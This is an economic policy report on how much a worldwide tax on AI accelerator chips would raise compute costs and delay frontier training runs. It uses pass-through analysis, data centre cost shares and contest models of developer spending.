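# How much a chip tax would delay frontier AI training runs

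## What a chip tax is and how it could delay a training run

A chip tax is an excise tax on AI accelerator chips, which supply most of the computing power, or "compute", behind modern AI. The government collects it as a percentage of the chip's price, either when the manufacturer sells the chip or when an importer brings it into the country. The tax makes compute more expensive. Some supporters want the revenue. Others hope the higher price would delay the most advanced AI systems, because developers would have to wait longer before they could afford the largest training runs. The length of that wait depends heavily on how developers respond to the higher price.

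### AI accelerators and frontier training runs

An AI accelerator is a processor that performs a very large number of simple arithmetic operations at once, chiefly the multiplications and additions that make up a neural network. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Google and Amazon also design accelerators. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that developers use this hardware both to train a model on large amounts of data and to run it each time someone submits a query, which is called inference.

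Most accelerators go to a handful of large companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft install hundreds of thousands of them in data centres, and all but Meta have long rented much of that capacity to others. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. The company that buys the chip, and would face the tax on it, is therefore often not the one that trains the model.

Training sets a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, by repeatedly adjusting them to fit the data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. A standard approximation for language models is six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of one. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest version of Meta's Llama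 3, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and, according to Faivre and Cen, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a hundred times as much. A frontier training run is one that uses about as much compute as the largest runs of its time. That amount keeps rising, and a run the size of GPT-3's, which was at the frontier in 2020, would now be far too small to qualify.

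The link between the size of a run and the number of chips is simple multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of training

If 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, run at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, they deliver about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Half as many chips deliver half as much in the same time.

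The size of a training run matters because a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute grows, provided that the developer increases parameters and data in step. Researchers call this relationship a scaling law. It follows a power law, so each further reduction of the error by a given proportion requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Models with lower prediction error also tend to do better on practical tasks, although it is hard to say in advance which ability will appear at which size. A developer that cannot get the chips for a run ten times larger loses the most predictable way to build a stronger model, though better methods can still raise capability at a given size.

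### Where chip taxes stand in late 2026

Chip taxes are a small part of the debate over taxing AI. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, includes two among its 34 options: a tax on computer equipment, and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. Data centre operators and the importers and exporters of chips would pay them. Most of the other options tax something else, such as data centres' electricity, AI companies' revenue, the tokens that models process, or employers who lay off workers. In the summary, Ramzanali gives several reasons for taxing AI, including raising revenue, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and checking the power of large companies, but does not mention delaying frontier training. Faivre and Cen come closer to that aim. They count the systemic risks of rapid frontier development among the costs that AI developers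 impose on other people, and one of their three arguments for taxing AI is that putting a price on a harmful activity gives firms a reason to do less of it.

Congress has focused mainly on related ideas. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes proposals for a tax on tokens and an excise on the energy that data centres use. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Senator Ron Wyden circulated a draft in August that would end federal tax breaks for data centres. One of those breaks lets a company deduct the whole cost of its equipment in the year of purchase. Removing it would raise the after-tax cost of accelerators somewhat, as a chip tax would. Faivre and Cen note that any of these measures has a procedural advantage over ordinary regulation, because the Senate can pass major tax bills by simple majority through the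 budget reconciliation process.

Public debate is more often about a "compute tax", a looser term. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* discusses the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood's distinction between taxes on the final users of AI services and taxes on computing resources or equipment. A chip tax is the second kind. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, has called a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation". Michel (2026) quotes this remark to attack it in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*. Johnson is concerned with the replacement of workers, which depends on how much AI firms use, and therefore on inference as much as training. Because both use the same chips, a chip tax would constrain both, but it need not constrain them equally, since a developer short of chips chooses what to cut.

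The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes the idea. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* argues that higher costs would discourage firms from adopting AI and so hold back productivity, that a compute tax would do little to protect the tax base, and that the mass unemployment it is meant to address is unlikely to happen. It also argues that an American tax would hardly slow global AI progress, because development is international and investment would move to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. Michel, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, agrees that development would move offshore.

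This is a reasonable criticism of a tax in one country, at least if the tax is on operating data centres, because a company can avoid it by building abroad. It leaves open what would happen if the tax applied everywhere. From here on, this report assumes that every frontier developer pays the tax, wherever it builds.

No such tax exists. The nearest thing to one in the United States is the 25 percent tariff on certain advanced semiconductors that President Trump imposed on 14 January 2026 under Section 232, a law that permits tariffs on national-security grounds. It covers only logic chips within set bands of performance and memory bandwidth, so it applies to AI accelerators but not laptops (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). Most buyers are exempt under seven exceptions: repairs, research, startups, the public sector, consumer electronics,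 civil industry and, most important here, American data centres. The data centre exception applies only to sites above 100 megawatts, roughly the electricity use of 80,000 American homes, but the clusters that train frontier models are well above that.

Importers paid little or no tariff on the $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units that entered the United States in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao's *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (2026). Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026) argues that the tariff order really targets AI chips bound for China.

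The exemption has seemed at risk for months. A Commerce Department review that could end it was due on 1 July, and Stan reported in late August that the department had not yet published it. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* then reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had announced a broad semiconductor tariff was coming, with relief for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States. On 23 October, CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) described the exemption as still under review and the wider tariff as in preparation. By early December the government had announced no change.

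The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group that wants the exemption kept and widened, estimates that a 25 percent tariff on chips and servers would put about $900 billion of planned American data centre investment between 2027 and 2031 at risk. Even apart from CCIA's interest in the exemption, that figure is a poor guide to delay. Stan's account of CCIA's earlier estimate, from June, describes the capacity at stake as "cancelled, delayed, or built elsewhere", and companies can still train models in data centres built abroad.

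The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) proposed a separate set of tariffs in November. USTR (2026) determined that 14 economies' policies on manufacturing capacity burden American commerce, which allows it to respond with duties under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) lists draft maximum rates from 15 percent, for Taiwan and South Korea among others, to 35 percent for Vietnam. None is in effect. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and 羅's *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (2026) reports that its draft exclusions include servers, processing units and integrated circuits. Power supplies, fans and heat exchangers imported separately would be taxed unless they are for civil aircraft. Written comments close on 5 January 2027, and hearings begin on 25 January.

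The tariff in force therefore does not apply to accelerators bound for large American data centres, and the drafts would not either. AI developers have hardly paid a tax on chips, so the tariff's first year provides almost no evidence of how they respond to one.

### Price elasticity and two benchmark buyers

Economists describe the response to a higher price with a number, the price elasticity of demand. It is the percentage by which the quantity bought falls for each one percent rise in price, written here as a positive number e. For large price changes the percentages compound, and if e stays constant the rule is

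new quantity ÷ old quantity = (new price ÷ old price)^(−e)

Suppose the price of compute doubles. A buyer with e = 0 purchases exactly what it would have purchased anyway and pays twice as much. Call it a fixed-quantity buyer. A buyer with e = 1 spends the same sum as before and comes home with half the compute. This is a fixed-budget buyer. With e = 1.5 the quantity drops to 2^(−1.5), or about 35 percent. (Multiplying 1.5 by the 100 percent price rise would give a fall of 150 percent, which is impossible; each successive cut applies only to what is left.)

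The table shows the three cases, with the buyer's original spending set at 100 and the whole doubling due to the tax.

| Buyer | Compute bought | Total spending | Tax revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed-quantity, e = 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Fixed-budget, e = 1 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| e = 1.5 | 35 | 71 | 35 |

The word "price-inelastic" causes a good deal of confusion. In textbooks it means an e below 1, but in conversation people apply it to any company that seems not to care about price. That could be a company that keeps its budget fixed when prices rise, or one that keeps buying the same quantity. Suppose a developer plans to spend $50 billion on compute, prices double, and it sticks to its budget. An onlooker could easily call it price-inelastic because its budget hasn't changed, but $50 billion now buys half as much compute, so its next training run will be smaller or later. To buy the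 original quantity, it would have to spend another $50 billion. Evidence that AI companies stick to their budgets when prices rise is therefore evidence that a tax would cause a real delay. Only evidence that they raise their budgets in full proportion to the price supports the claim that a tax would cause none.

The table also shows a tradeoff between revenue and delay. At a given tax rate, the fixed-quantity buyer pays the most tax and is not delayed at all. Michel argues against a compute tax because he considers the AI tax base too elastic to raise much revenue. Some of that elasticity is relocation, which a tax on every developer would remove. The remaining elasticity would still reduce revenue, but a tax meant to cause delay depends on it.

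### The chain from tax to delay

Between the tax rate and a later training run lie several steps, and each can weaken the effect.

A chip tax must first raise the price buyers pay. The seller may absorb part of the tax by accepting a lower margin, and the cost of training compute also includes buildings, networking and electricity. A 25 percent chip tax therefore raises the cost of compute by less than 25 percent unless those other costs rise as well. Elasticity measures how strongly buyers then respond to the new price.

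A developer with less total compute doesn't necessarily have to shrink its frontier run. Developers divide their compute among training, research experiments and inference for customers. A developer that loses a fifth of its total can cut only experiments and inference and leave its largest run untouched, though this would reduce its research and income. It can also train on fewer chips for longer.

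If a chip tax shrinks the largest training run, the length of the delay depends on how fast training compute is growing. A run half as large as it would have been is the size developers would have reached one doubling earlier without the tax. Halving the largest run therefore causes a delay of six months if the largest runs double in size every six months, or two years if they double every two years. The same tax causes a longer delay when compute is growing slowly. Compute grows partly because budgets rise and partly because chips deliver more computation per dollar each year.

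The final step is how a delayed training run affects when a capability arrives. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that reduce the compute needed for a given capability, continues during the delay. A developer whose run is a year late may by then need less compute to reach the same capability, so the capability could arrive less than a year late. It could also arrive more than a year late if the tax slows algorithmic progress, because researchers find many of those improvements by running experiments, which also need chips.

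## How much of the tax reaches the cost of training compute

A 100 percent chip tax would raise the cost of training compute by less than 100 percent, because sellers may absorb some of the tax, data centres have costs other than chips, and the tax would not apply to chips already installed.

### When factories limit supply

Suppose the world's factories can make at most a million accelerators this year, and buyers want exactly a million at a going price of 1 per chip. The government then adds a 100 percent tax. If sellers kept charging 1, buyers would face a total of 2 and some chips would go unsold. To sell the whole million, sellers have to cut their price to 0.5, so that buyers pay 1 including the tax. Buyers then pay the same total and get the same number of chips as they would without the tax, so the tax raises revenue without delaying training runs.

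The seller will absorb the tax as long as the amount it keeps covers the cost of making the chip. If that cost is 25 percent of the price the buyer pays, the seller can absorb a tax of up to 300 percent of the amount it keeps. At that limit, it keeps 25 percent of the buyer's price and the government takes 75 percent.

In 2026, an AI accelerator needs a processor from one of the most advanced factories, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and specialised packaging to join the two, and a shortage of any of them caps output. Nvidia therefore orders parts years ahead. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly for memory, according to NVIDIA's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary*. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) puts them at $390 billion a quarter later. These orders limit how many chips Nvidia can sell in the near term. They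 also give it a strong reason to sell all of those chips, since it has already promised to pay for much of what goes into them.

When chips are scarce, a seller may charge less than buyers would pay, perhaps to keep their goodwill, and make some of them wait. A tax can then raise the buyer's price, because other customers in the queue would pay more. The number of chips sold stays the same until the tax has closed the gap between the price and what buyers would pay. There are signs of such a queue. Gerut's *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* (2026) reports that Microsoft expected to remain short of capacity through 2026 even after raising its spending, though a lack of power or finished buildings could also explain the shortage. With or without a queue, a worldwide tax cannot reduce the number of chips delivered while supply is fixed and every chip is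 sold.

### When a dominant seller sets the price

Over a longer period, factories can expand, and the buyer's price then depends on what Nvidia chooses to charge. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, which means that goods it sells for $1 cost it about $0.25 to produce. This is an average across all its products, but data centre equipment brings in 93 percent of its revenue.

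A seller with this much market power chooses the price that earns it the most profit. Let p be the total the buyer pays and t the tax rate. The seller keeps p ÷ (1 + t), and its profit is

profit = [p ÷ (1 + t) − cost] × quantity sold at p

which is the same as

profit = [p − (1 + t) × cost] × quantity sold at p ÷ (1 + t)

The final division by (1 + t) reduces the profit but doesn't change which p maximizes it. The rest of the expression is the profit of an untaxed seller whose costs are (1 + t) times as high. Under a 100 percent tax, Nvidia would therefore set the buyer's price as if a chip cost 0.50 to make instead of 0.25. How much the price rises depends on how the quantity demanded falls as the price increases.

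If demand has a constant elasticity, the most profitable price is a fixed multiple of the seller's cost. Here the multiple is four, so when the tax raises the cost from 0.25 to 0.50, the buyer's price doubles from 1 to 2. If demand is linear, each extra cent on the price reduces sales by the same number of units, and the most profitable price is halfway between the cost and the price at which nobody buys. That upper limit must be 1.75 for the pre-tax price of 1 to be the most profitable, so the tax raises the buyer's price to 1.125, an increase of 12.5 percent. If demand is exponential, each extra cent reduces sales by the same percentage, and the seller adds a fixed 0.75 to its cost. The tax then raises the buyer's price to 1.25, which is between the other two results.

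| Market | Buyer pays | Seller keeps | Fall in chips sold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant-elasticity demand | 2.00 | 1.00 | 60% |
| Exponential demand | 1.25 | 0.63 | 28% |
| Linear demand | 1.13 | 0.56 | 17% |
| Fixed supply | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0% |

Before the tax, all four markets have the same price and the same production cost. Nobody knows which demand curve is right for AI chips, because Nvidia's sales at twice today's price have never been observed. The linear result is probably too low, since it assumes that every customer would stop buying if prices rose by 75 percent. Economic models usually assume constant elasticity as a shortcut, and it is the only one of the four curves under which the buyer's price rises by the full rate of the tax.

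Nvidia's recent experience with more expensive memory is evidence against assuming constant-elasticity demand. Under that assumption, a rise in costs would leave the gross margin at 75 percent, because the price would always be four times the cost. Instead, the company expects 71 to 72 percent for the current quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Moriarty (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'*, reports that Huang lowered expectations for the next fiscal year to 72 to 73 percent after absorbing cost increases. TMTPost's *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量* attributes the margin's expected recovery from its low point to price rises and to new products with higher margins. Nvidia seems to raise its prices late, and by a smaller percentage than its costs have risen.

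The lower margin doesn't show that Nvidia bore the extra cost itself. If the cost of a chip rose from 0.25 to 0.285 of the original price and Nvidia raised its price by the same 0.035, the margin would still fall to about 72.5 percent. A seller facing exponential demand would raise its price this way, and under a 100 percent tax it would let the buyer's price rise by 25 percent. One episode, during a shortage and a change of product generation, can't establish how much a tax would raise the buyer's price, but it suggests that a 100 percent tax would probably raise it by well under 100 percent.

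### Lower margins and later capacity

A tax that the seller absorbs today may still reach buyers in a few years. The economist Albrecht (2026) argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that when investors can easily put their money elsewhere, a tax on capital does not stay with its owners, and that a compute tax discourages the investment that makes AI cheaper. By the same argument, if a chip tax lowers the expected return on a new factory relative to other projects, companies build less. Some years later, fewer chips come to market than would have without the tax, and their price rises until building factories is profitable again. By then buyers bear much of the tax.

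How strong this effect is depends on whose profits the tax cuts. Nvidia designs chips but does not own the factories, called foundries, that make them, and the foundry's share of a data centre's cost is small. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an account of research by the brokerage Bernstein, puts it at 2.5 to 3 percent of capital cost when the servers use Nvidia's GB200, or about $1.1 billion per gigawatt of electrical capacity. Nvidia could therefore lose a lot of profit and still pay its foundry the same price.

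Nvidia's latest accounts suggest that it could absorb even a 100 percent tax and still make a profit. In the October quarter it had revenue of $115.8 billion, production costs of about $29 billion and operating expenses of $9.2 billion, which left an operating profit of $77.5 billion. If a 100 percent tax had applied to everything it sold and Nvidia had absorbed all of it, revenue would have been $57.9 billion and operating profit about $19.5 billion. Nvidia would still have received about twice what each chip cost to make, so it would still have had good reason to order more.

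Memory makers are more exposed to the tax. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts high-bandwidth memory at 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024. If memory is the scarce input, its price depends on how much Nvidia and its rivals will bid for it, and a tax on finished chips reduces what they can afford to bid. Memory makers would then earn less from expanding and build fewer new factories. The tax would probably raise chip prices only slightly while supply is tight, and more later, once the lack of new factories limits supply.

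### The chip share of compute cost

Whatever increase does reach the price of chips applies to only part of the bill for compute:

percentage rise in compute cost = chip share of compute cost × percentage rise in chip price

The research group Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year if a large American cloud company owns it and fills it with Nvidia GB200 servers. This estimate spreads the price of the equipment and buildings over their useful lives, with a charge for the capital tied up in them, and adds electricity, maintenance, staff, land, water and taxes. Servers make up 60 percent of the total, and the rest is networking, the building and its cooling, power and everything else.

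If chips make up 60 percent of the cost of compute, a 100 percent tax passed on in full to buyers raises that cost by 60 percent, and a 25 percent tax raises it by 15 percent. The 100 percent tax raises it by 15 percent if the seller faces exponential demand and by 7.5 percent if demand is linear.

Other breakdowns give similar proportions, although most count only the initial investment, not running costs. Gerut reports that about two thirds of Microsoft's capital spending goes to processors. In Bernstein's figures, mechanical and electrical systems such as generators, transformers and cooling make up close to a third of the total. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares the cost of a 400-megawatt data centre in the two countries. It finds that hardware and construction explain nearly all of the difference, and treats power and water as almost negligible.

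For a tax on chips alone, 60 percent is probably too high, because a server's price also covers circuit boards, cooling plates, power supplies and the assembler's margin. *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calculates that a 100 percent tariff on semiconductors could raise the cost of AI servers by as much as 75 percent. This suggests that chips of all kinds make up at most about three quarters of a server's cost. Three quarters of 60 percent is 45 percent, and the share for accelerators alone would be somewhat lower.

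The share of a developer's spending that is taxed also depends on how long its equipment lasts. In Epoch AI's model, the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if computing equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. A developer that replaces its chips quickly to stay at the frontier therefore spends a larger share of its money on taxed chips. It can reduce the effect of the tax by keeping each chip longer.

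### CCIA's estimate for tariffs on data centre hardware

CCIA, a lobby group that wants to keep the data centre exemption, has made the most detailed public calculation of this kind, though for an American tariff rather than a worldwide tax. *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (June 2026) takes the 78 percent of data centre spending that goes to servers, networking and storage, assumes that the United States imports 80 percent of that equipment, and applies a 25 percent tariff. Multiplying the three gives 15.6 percent, which CCIA treats as a tax on building a data centre. It assumes that sellers pass on close to 100 percent of the tariff to buyers.

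CCIA then assumes a response for each type of builder. Large cloud companies, which account for 60 percent of planned construction and fund it from their own cash flow, would postpone or move abroad 10 percent of their plans. Companies that build with borrowed money, such as CoreWeave and Crusoe, account for 30 percent of construction and would drop, delay or move 40 percent of theirs, because the tariff would cancel out roughly the entire return their investors expect. The remaining builders would delay or relocate 20 percent. The weighted average is 20 percent, or about $450 billion over five years. CCIA's October update applies the same model to larger construction plans and arrives at $900 billion over five years, or about $180 billion a year.

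The $180 billion is lost investment and output, not the tariff companies would pay. In June CCIA put the tariff bill at roughly $70 billion a year before any cancellations, and the loss of investment and output at $90 billion. The tariff bill follows from the multiplication, but the loss depends on response rates that CCIA judged for itself rather than estimated from past behaviour. Stan notes that CCIA's members include companies that would pay the tariff.

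Stan considers the 80 percent import share the assumption that matters most. That share does not matter for a tax on every developer, and a 25 percent charge on all computing equipment would add 19.5 percent to construction cost if sellers passed it on in full. But full pass-through is much harder to defend for a worldwide tax, because manufacturers would have no untaxed customers. When only American buyers pay, manufacturers can sell their chips elsewhere at the untaxed price, so Americans have to match that price and pay the tariff on top. CCIA itself stressed in October that the supply of critical inputs cannot keep up with demand, and under those conditions sellers would absorb much of a worldwide tax. The response rates don't apply to a worldwide tax either, since they include relocation abroad.

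In CCIA's alternative scenarios, exempting servers would reduce the 15.6 percent to about 4.7 percent, because most of the chips enter the country already mounted in servers. A chip tax at the border would therefore miss most of the chips it is meant to tax unless it also covered those in servers.

### Companies that design their own chips

Google and Amazon design their own accelerators and pay manufacturing partners to produce them, so they do not pay a designer's margin of 75 percent. If the government charges the tax on the price at manufacture or import, the taxable value of these chips may be little more than their procurement cost.

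Under a tax on the transaction price, Google would owe about 40 percent as much as a buyer of Nvidia GB300s for the same performance on paper. This estimate uses Epoch AI's data on chip sales, which value Nvidia's products at their sale price and those of Google and Amazon at procurement cost. On that basis, at the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.88 times as much performance per dollar as an Nvidia H100 at its 2025 price, and the GB300 delivered 2.33 times as much. Epoch warns that this method makes Google's chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer, but procurement cost is the amount on which Google would legally owe the tax.

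Google would also have less protection from the tax it did owe. Nvidia can absorb some of the tax by cutting its margin, whereas a company that designs its own chips depends on its manufacturing partners to cut theirs. Suppose a buyer of Nvidia hardware spends 60 on chips and 40 on everything else. For the same performance, Google might spend 24 on chips and, if its other costs are similar, 40 on everything else. A 100 percent tax that doubled both chip bills would raise the Nvidia buyer's costs by 60 percent and Google's by 37.5 percent. But if Nvidia absorbed most of the tax, its customer's costs could rise by less than Google's.

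Over time, the lower tax base would encourage developers to design their own chips, and the tax would cause less delay if most of them could reduce it this way. A legislature could prevent this by taxing a constructed price, meaning what similar chips sell for between unrelated companies, as existing American excises do for some goods that manufacturers use themselves. That price will be easier to establish now that Google and its partner Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to outside customers. The legislature could instead charge a fixed sum per unit of computing performance, which would treat all designs alike but would no longer be a percentage of the price.

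### Chips already installed

A tax on new chips does not apply to those already running in data centres, so the share of computing power it covers depends on how quickly new chips are added. If the world's stock of computing power triples in a year, two thirds of the stock at the end of that year is new and therefore taxed.

Tripling in a year is close to the recent pace. Summing the quarterly sales in Epoch AI's data shows that the total computing power of AI chips sold since the start of 2023 grew about 3.5-fold during 2025, so chips sold that year made up about 71 percent of the total by its end. The data include some chips that were still waiting for a data centre and leave out those sold before 2023.

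The existing stock of untaxed chips softens the tax's early effect on the total number of chips. Suppose that the stock would triple every year without the tax, that the tax halves purchases of new chips each year, and that no chips wear out.

| Years after the tax begins | Stock without the tax | Taxed share of that stock | Stock with purchases halved | Shortfall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
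| 1 | 3 | 67% | 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 9 | 89% | 5 | 44% |
| 3 | 27 | 96% | 14 | 48% |

After one year the world has a third less computing power than it would have had. The drop is smaller than the halving in purchases because older chips are still in use. By the third year those chips provide little of the total computing power.

Developers that rent compute may not benefit from the old chips' exemption. An hour on an untaxed chip is worth as much to them as an hour on an identical taxed one, so if the tax makes new capacity more expensive, cloud companies can raise the rent on both. The owners of the old chips then receive the gain. A developer with a long fixed-price contract is protected until the contract ends.

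Frontier training also relies on new hardware more than AI computing as a whole does. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, slightly more than tripling each year. A company that wants to break the record next year has to fill most of the site with chips it has not yet received, and it would pay the tax on those.

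Buyers who know a tax is coming will try to take delivery before it starts. They can't bring many deliveries forward while factories are running at full capacity, but a year's notice and some spare capacity could enlarge the untaxed stock considerably. Governments raising cigarette excises sometimes deal with the same problem through a floor stocks tax, a one-time charge on goods that sellers already hold when the new rate begins. A similar charge on accelerators would also have to cover chips in buyers' own warehouses, since data centre operators buy them to use, not to resell.

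## Why rivals may keep spending when compute costs more

When compute becomes more expensive, a developer can buy less, spend more, or do some of both. People commonly give three reasons to expect frontier developers to spend more: the company that gets ahead in AI may win most of the market, investors have been willing to supply enormous sums, and AI revenue is growing fast. These are good reasons to expect large budgets, but much weaker reasons to expect developers to buy as much compute after a chip tax as before it.

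### A race for a prize

Economists study winner-take-all competition with a model known as a Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) sets out the standard version. Each of n rivals buys an amount of compute x at a unit cost c. One of them wins a prize worth V, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of all the compute bought. If y is the compute that its competitors buy between them, a rival's expected profit is

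expected profit = V × x ÷ (x + y) − c × x

One more unit of compute raises its chance of winning by y ÷ (x + y)². The rival keeps buying until the value of that gain has fallen to the cost of the unit:

V × y ÷ (x + y)² = c

If the rivals are all alike, they buy the same amount, so y = (n − 1)x and the total is nx. Substituting these gives

x = (n − 1)V ÷ (n²c)

and therefore

spending = c × x = (n − 1)V ÷ n²

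The formula for spending does not include the unit cost of compute. With four rivals and a prize of $1 trillion, each spends $187.5 billion. If the unit cost doubles, each still spends $187.5 billion and gets half as much compute. Rivals in this kind of race are therefore fixed-budget buyers (e = 1), not fixed-quantity buyers.

This happens because only relative compute matters. When everyone pays the same price, a developer's share of the compute equals its share of the spending. A tax reduces the compute each dollar buys by the same proportion for every rival, so their odds of winning don't change. Each rival's expected profit also stays at V ÷ n², or $62.5 billion.

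The formula is the same whether one rival wins the whole prize or V is a market that the rivals divide in proportion to their compute. A fiercer race doesn't change the elasticity either. If the largest buyer were certain to win, rivals would have to vary their bids unpredictably, but each would spend $250 billion on average, whatever the price of compute.

The result depends on the tax reaching everyone. If compute became 50 percent more expensive for only one of the four developers, that developer would do best to leave the race. So how a company reacts when only its own costs rise is weak evidence of how it would react to a tax that its competitors also pay.

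A worldwide tax could still affect developers unequally, because companies that design their own chips may owe less. In the earlier example, a 100 percent tax that was fully passed on raised costs by 60 percent for a buyer of Nvidia hardware and by 37.5 percent for Google. In a two-way race between them, Google's compute would fall by 30 percent and the Nvidia buyer's by 40 percent. Both would spend slightly less than before, because each has less reason to spend when the race is more lopsided.

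Some indirect evidence suggests that the race drives developers' decisions. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that each put half their compute into research. At that speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard of a catastrophe by 0.083. Each lab is impatient for profit and bears only part of the danger, but for those reasons alone it would pass up a reduction of only 0.0075. Gan attributes the rest to the contest for commercial leadership. However, Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the labs race at the assumed speed, rather than measuring it independently. The model also takes the growth of compute as given, so it includes no price that labs could respond to.

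### Why purchases might fall less

Developers may need a minimum amount of compute to compete at all. Suppose that the first m units earn no chance of winning and only compute beyond them counts. Each rival then buys

x = m + (n − 1)V ÷ (n²c)

Suppose a unit of compute costs $1 billion before the tax and m is 20. With four rivals and a prize of $1 trillion, each rival buys 207.5 units before the price doubles and about 114 afterwards. Purchases therefore fall by 45 percent instead of 50, an elasticity of 0.87.

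A larger minimum would reduce the elasticity further, but only up to a point, because each rival has to cover the minimum from its expected profit of $62.5 billion. If the minimum is more than about 31 units, doubling the price makes it cost more than that profit, and four rivals can no longer all expect to break even. At that limit the elasticity is about 0.8. With only two rivals, each would expect more profit and could cover a larger minimum, so the elasticity could be as low as 0.6.

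Being able to borrow more lets a developer raise its budget but doesn't give it a reason to. In the contest, each rival stops at $187.5 billion because spending more wouldn't be profitable, even with spare credit. Spare credit matters when a developer has another reason to spend more, such as a minimum scale it must reach or orders it has promised to fill. If every rival has already borrowed all it can, their budgets can't rise, so doubling the price of compute halves the amount they can buy, even if they would all like to spend more.

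If AI becomes more valuable every year, budgets rise every year, with or without a tax. A rise in spending after a tax begins therefore doesn't show that developers don't care about the price, because they might have bought twice as much compute without the tax. Growth in the prize reduces the elasticity only if expensive compute itself makes the prize larger, which could happen if AI companies charged their customers more and the customers kept paying. If doubling the price of compute raised the prize by 20 percent, each rival would spend $225 billion and buy 60 percent as much compute as before, an elasticity of 0.74.

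The prize could also shrink, because developers with less compute build weaker systems, which may be worth less. If the prize is proportional to total compute raised to a power g, the price elasticity of demand for compute is 1 ÷ (1 − g) in magnitude. If g is 0.25, doubling the price of compute cuts the amount used by 60 percent.

### Why purchases might fall more

If a higher price drives some rivals out, total purchases fall by more than half. But each remaining company spends more, because it has fewer competitors and so a better chance of winning. The table shows what happens when the price doubles in the four-way race for $1 trillion.

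| Rivals left after the price doubles | Spending by each | Fall in compute of each remaining rival | Fall in total compute |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | $187.5 billion | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | $222 billion | 41% | 56% |
| 2 | $250 billion | 33% | 67% |

As the race narrows from four companies to two, the elasticity of total purchases rises from 1 to about 1.6, while the elasticity of the remaining companies' purchases falls to about 0.6. The size of the largest training run depends on the largest developers' compute, not the industry's total. A tax that drove out weaker companies could therefore delay frontier runs by less than one that left all four in the race. The exception is a tax that left only one company, because it would have no rivals.

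Lenders and investors can also withdraw money. If doubling the price of compute made them cut a developer's funding by 20 percent, the developer would buy 40 percent of its original compute, an elasticity of 1.3.

### Compute prices and safety

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a contest of this kind to study how the price of compute affects the risk of a disaster. Each developer buys compute at a common price and divides it between performance and safety. Performance is proportional to the compute used for it, raised to a power β, and a developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. Safety grows with the compute used for it, raised to a power α, but falls as performance rises. A third parameter, θ, sets how much it falls, so a high θ means that stronger systems are much harder to make safe. If a disaster happens,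 no developer receives the prize.

Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, a higher compute price makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α ÷ β, and otherwise does not. If a developer's compute for safety research and for performance are both multiplied by k, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by k^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a tax halves both uses of compute. If θ is 1.5, those odds improve by 19 percent, because the reduction in danger from lower performance outweighs the loss of safety research. If θ is 0.5, they worsen by 16 percent.

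The paper does not estimate an elasticity of demand for compute, but its equations imply one. When they are written in terms of spending, the chance of winning does not depend on the price of compute, just as in the simpler contest. The price remains only in the safety term. If θ equals α ÷ β, it drops out of that term too, and the elasticity is exactly 1. At other values of θ, the price affects the chance that anyone survives to collect the prize, so budgets can change.

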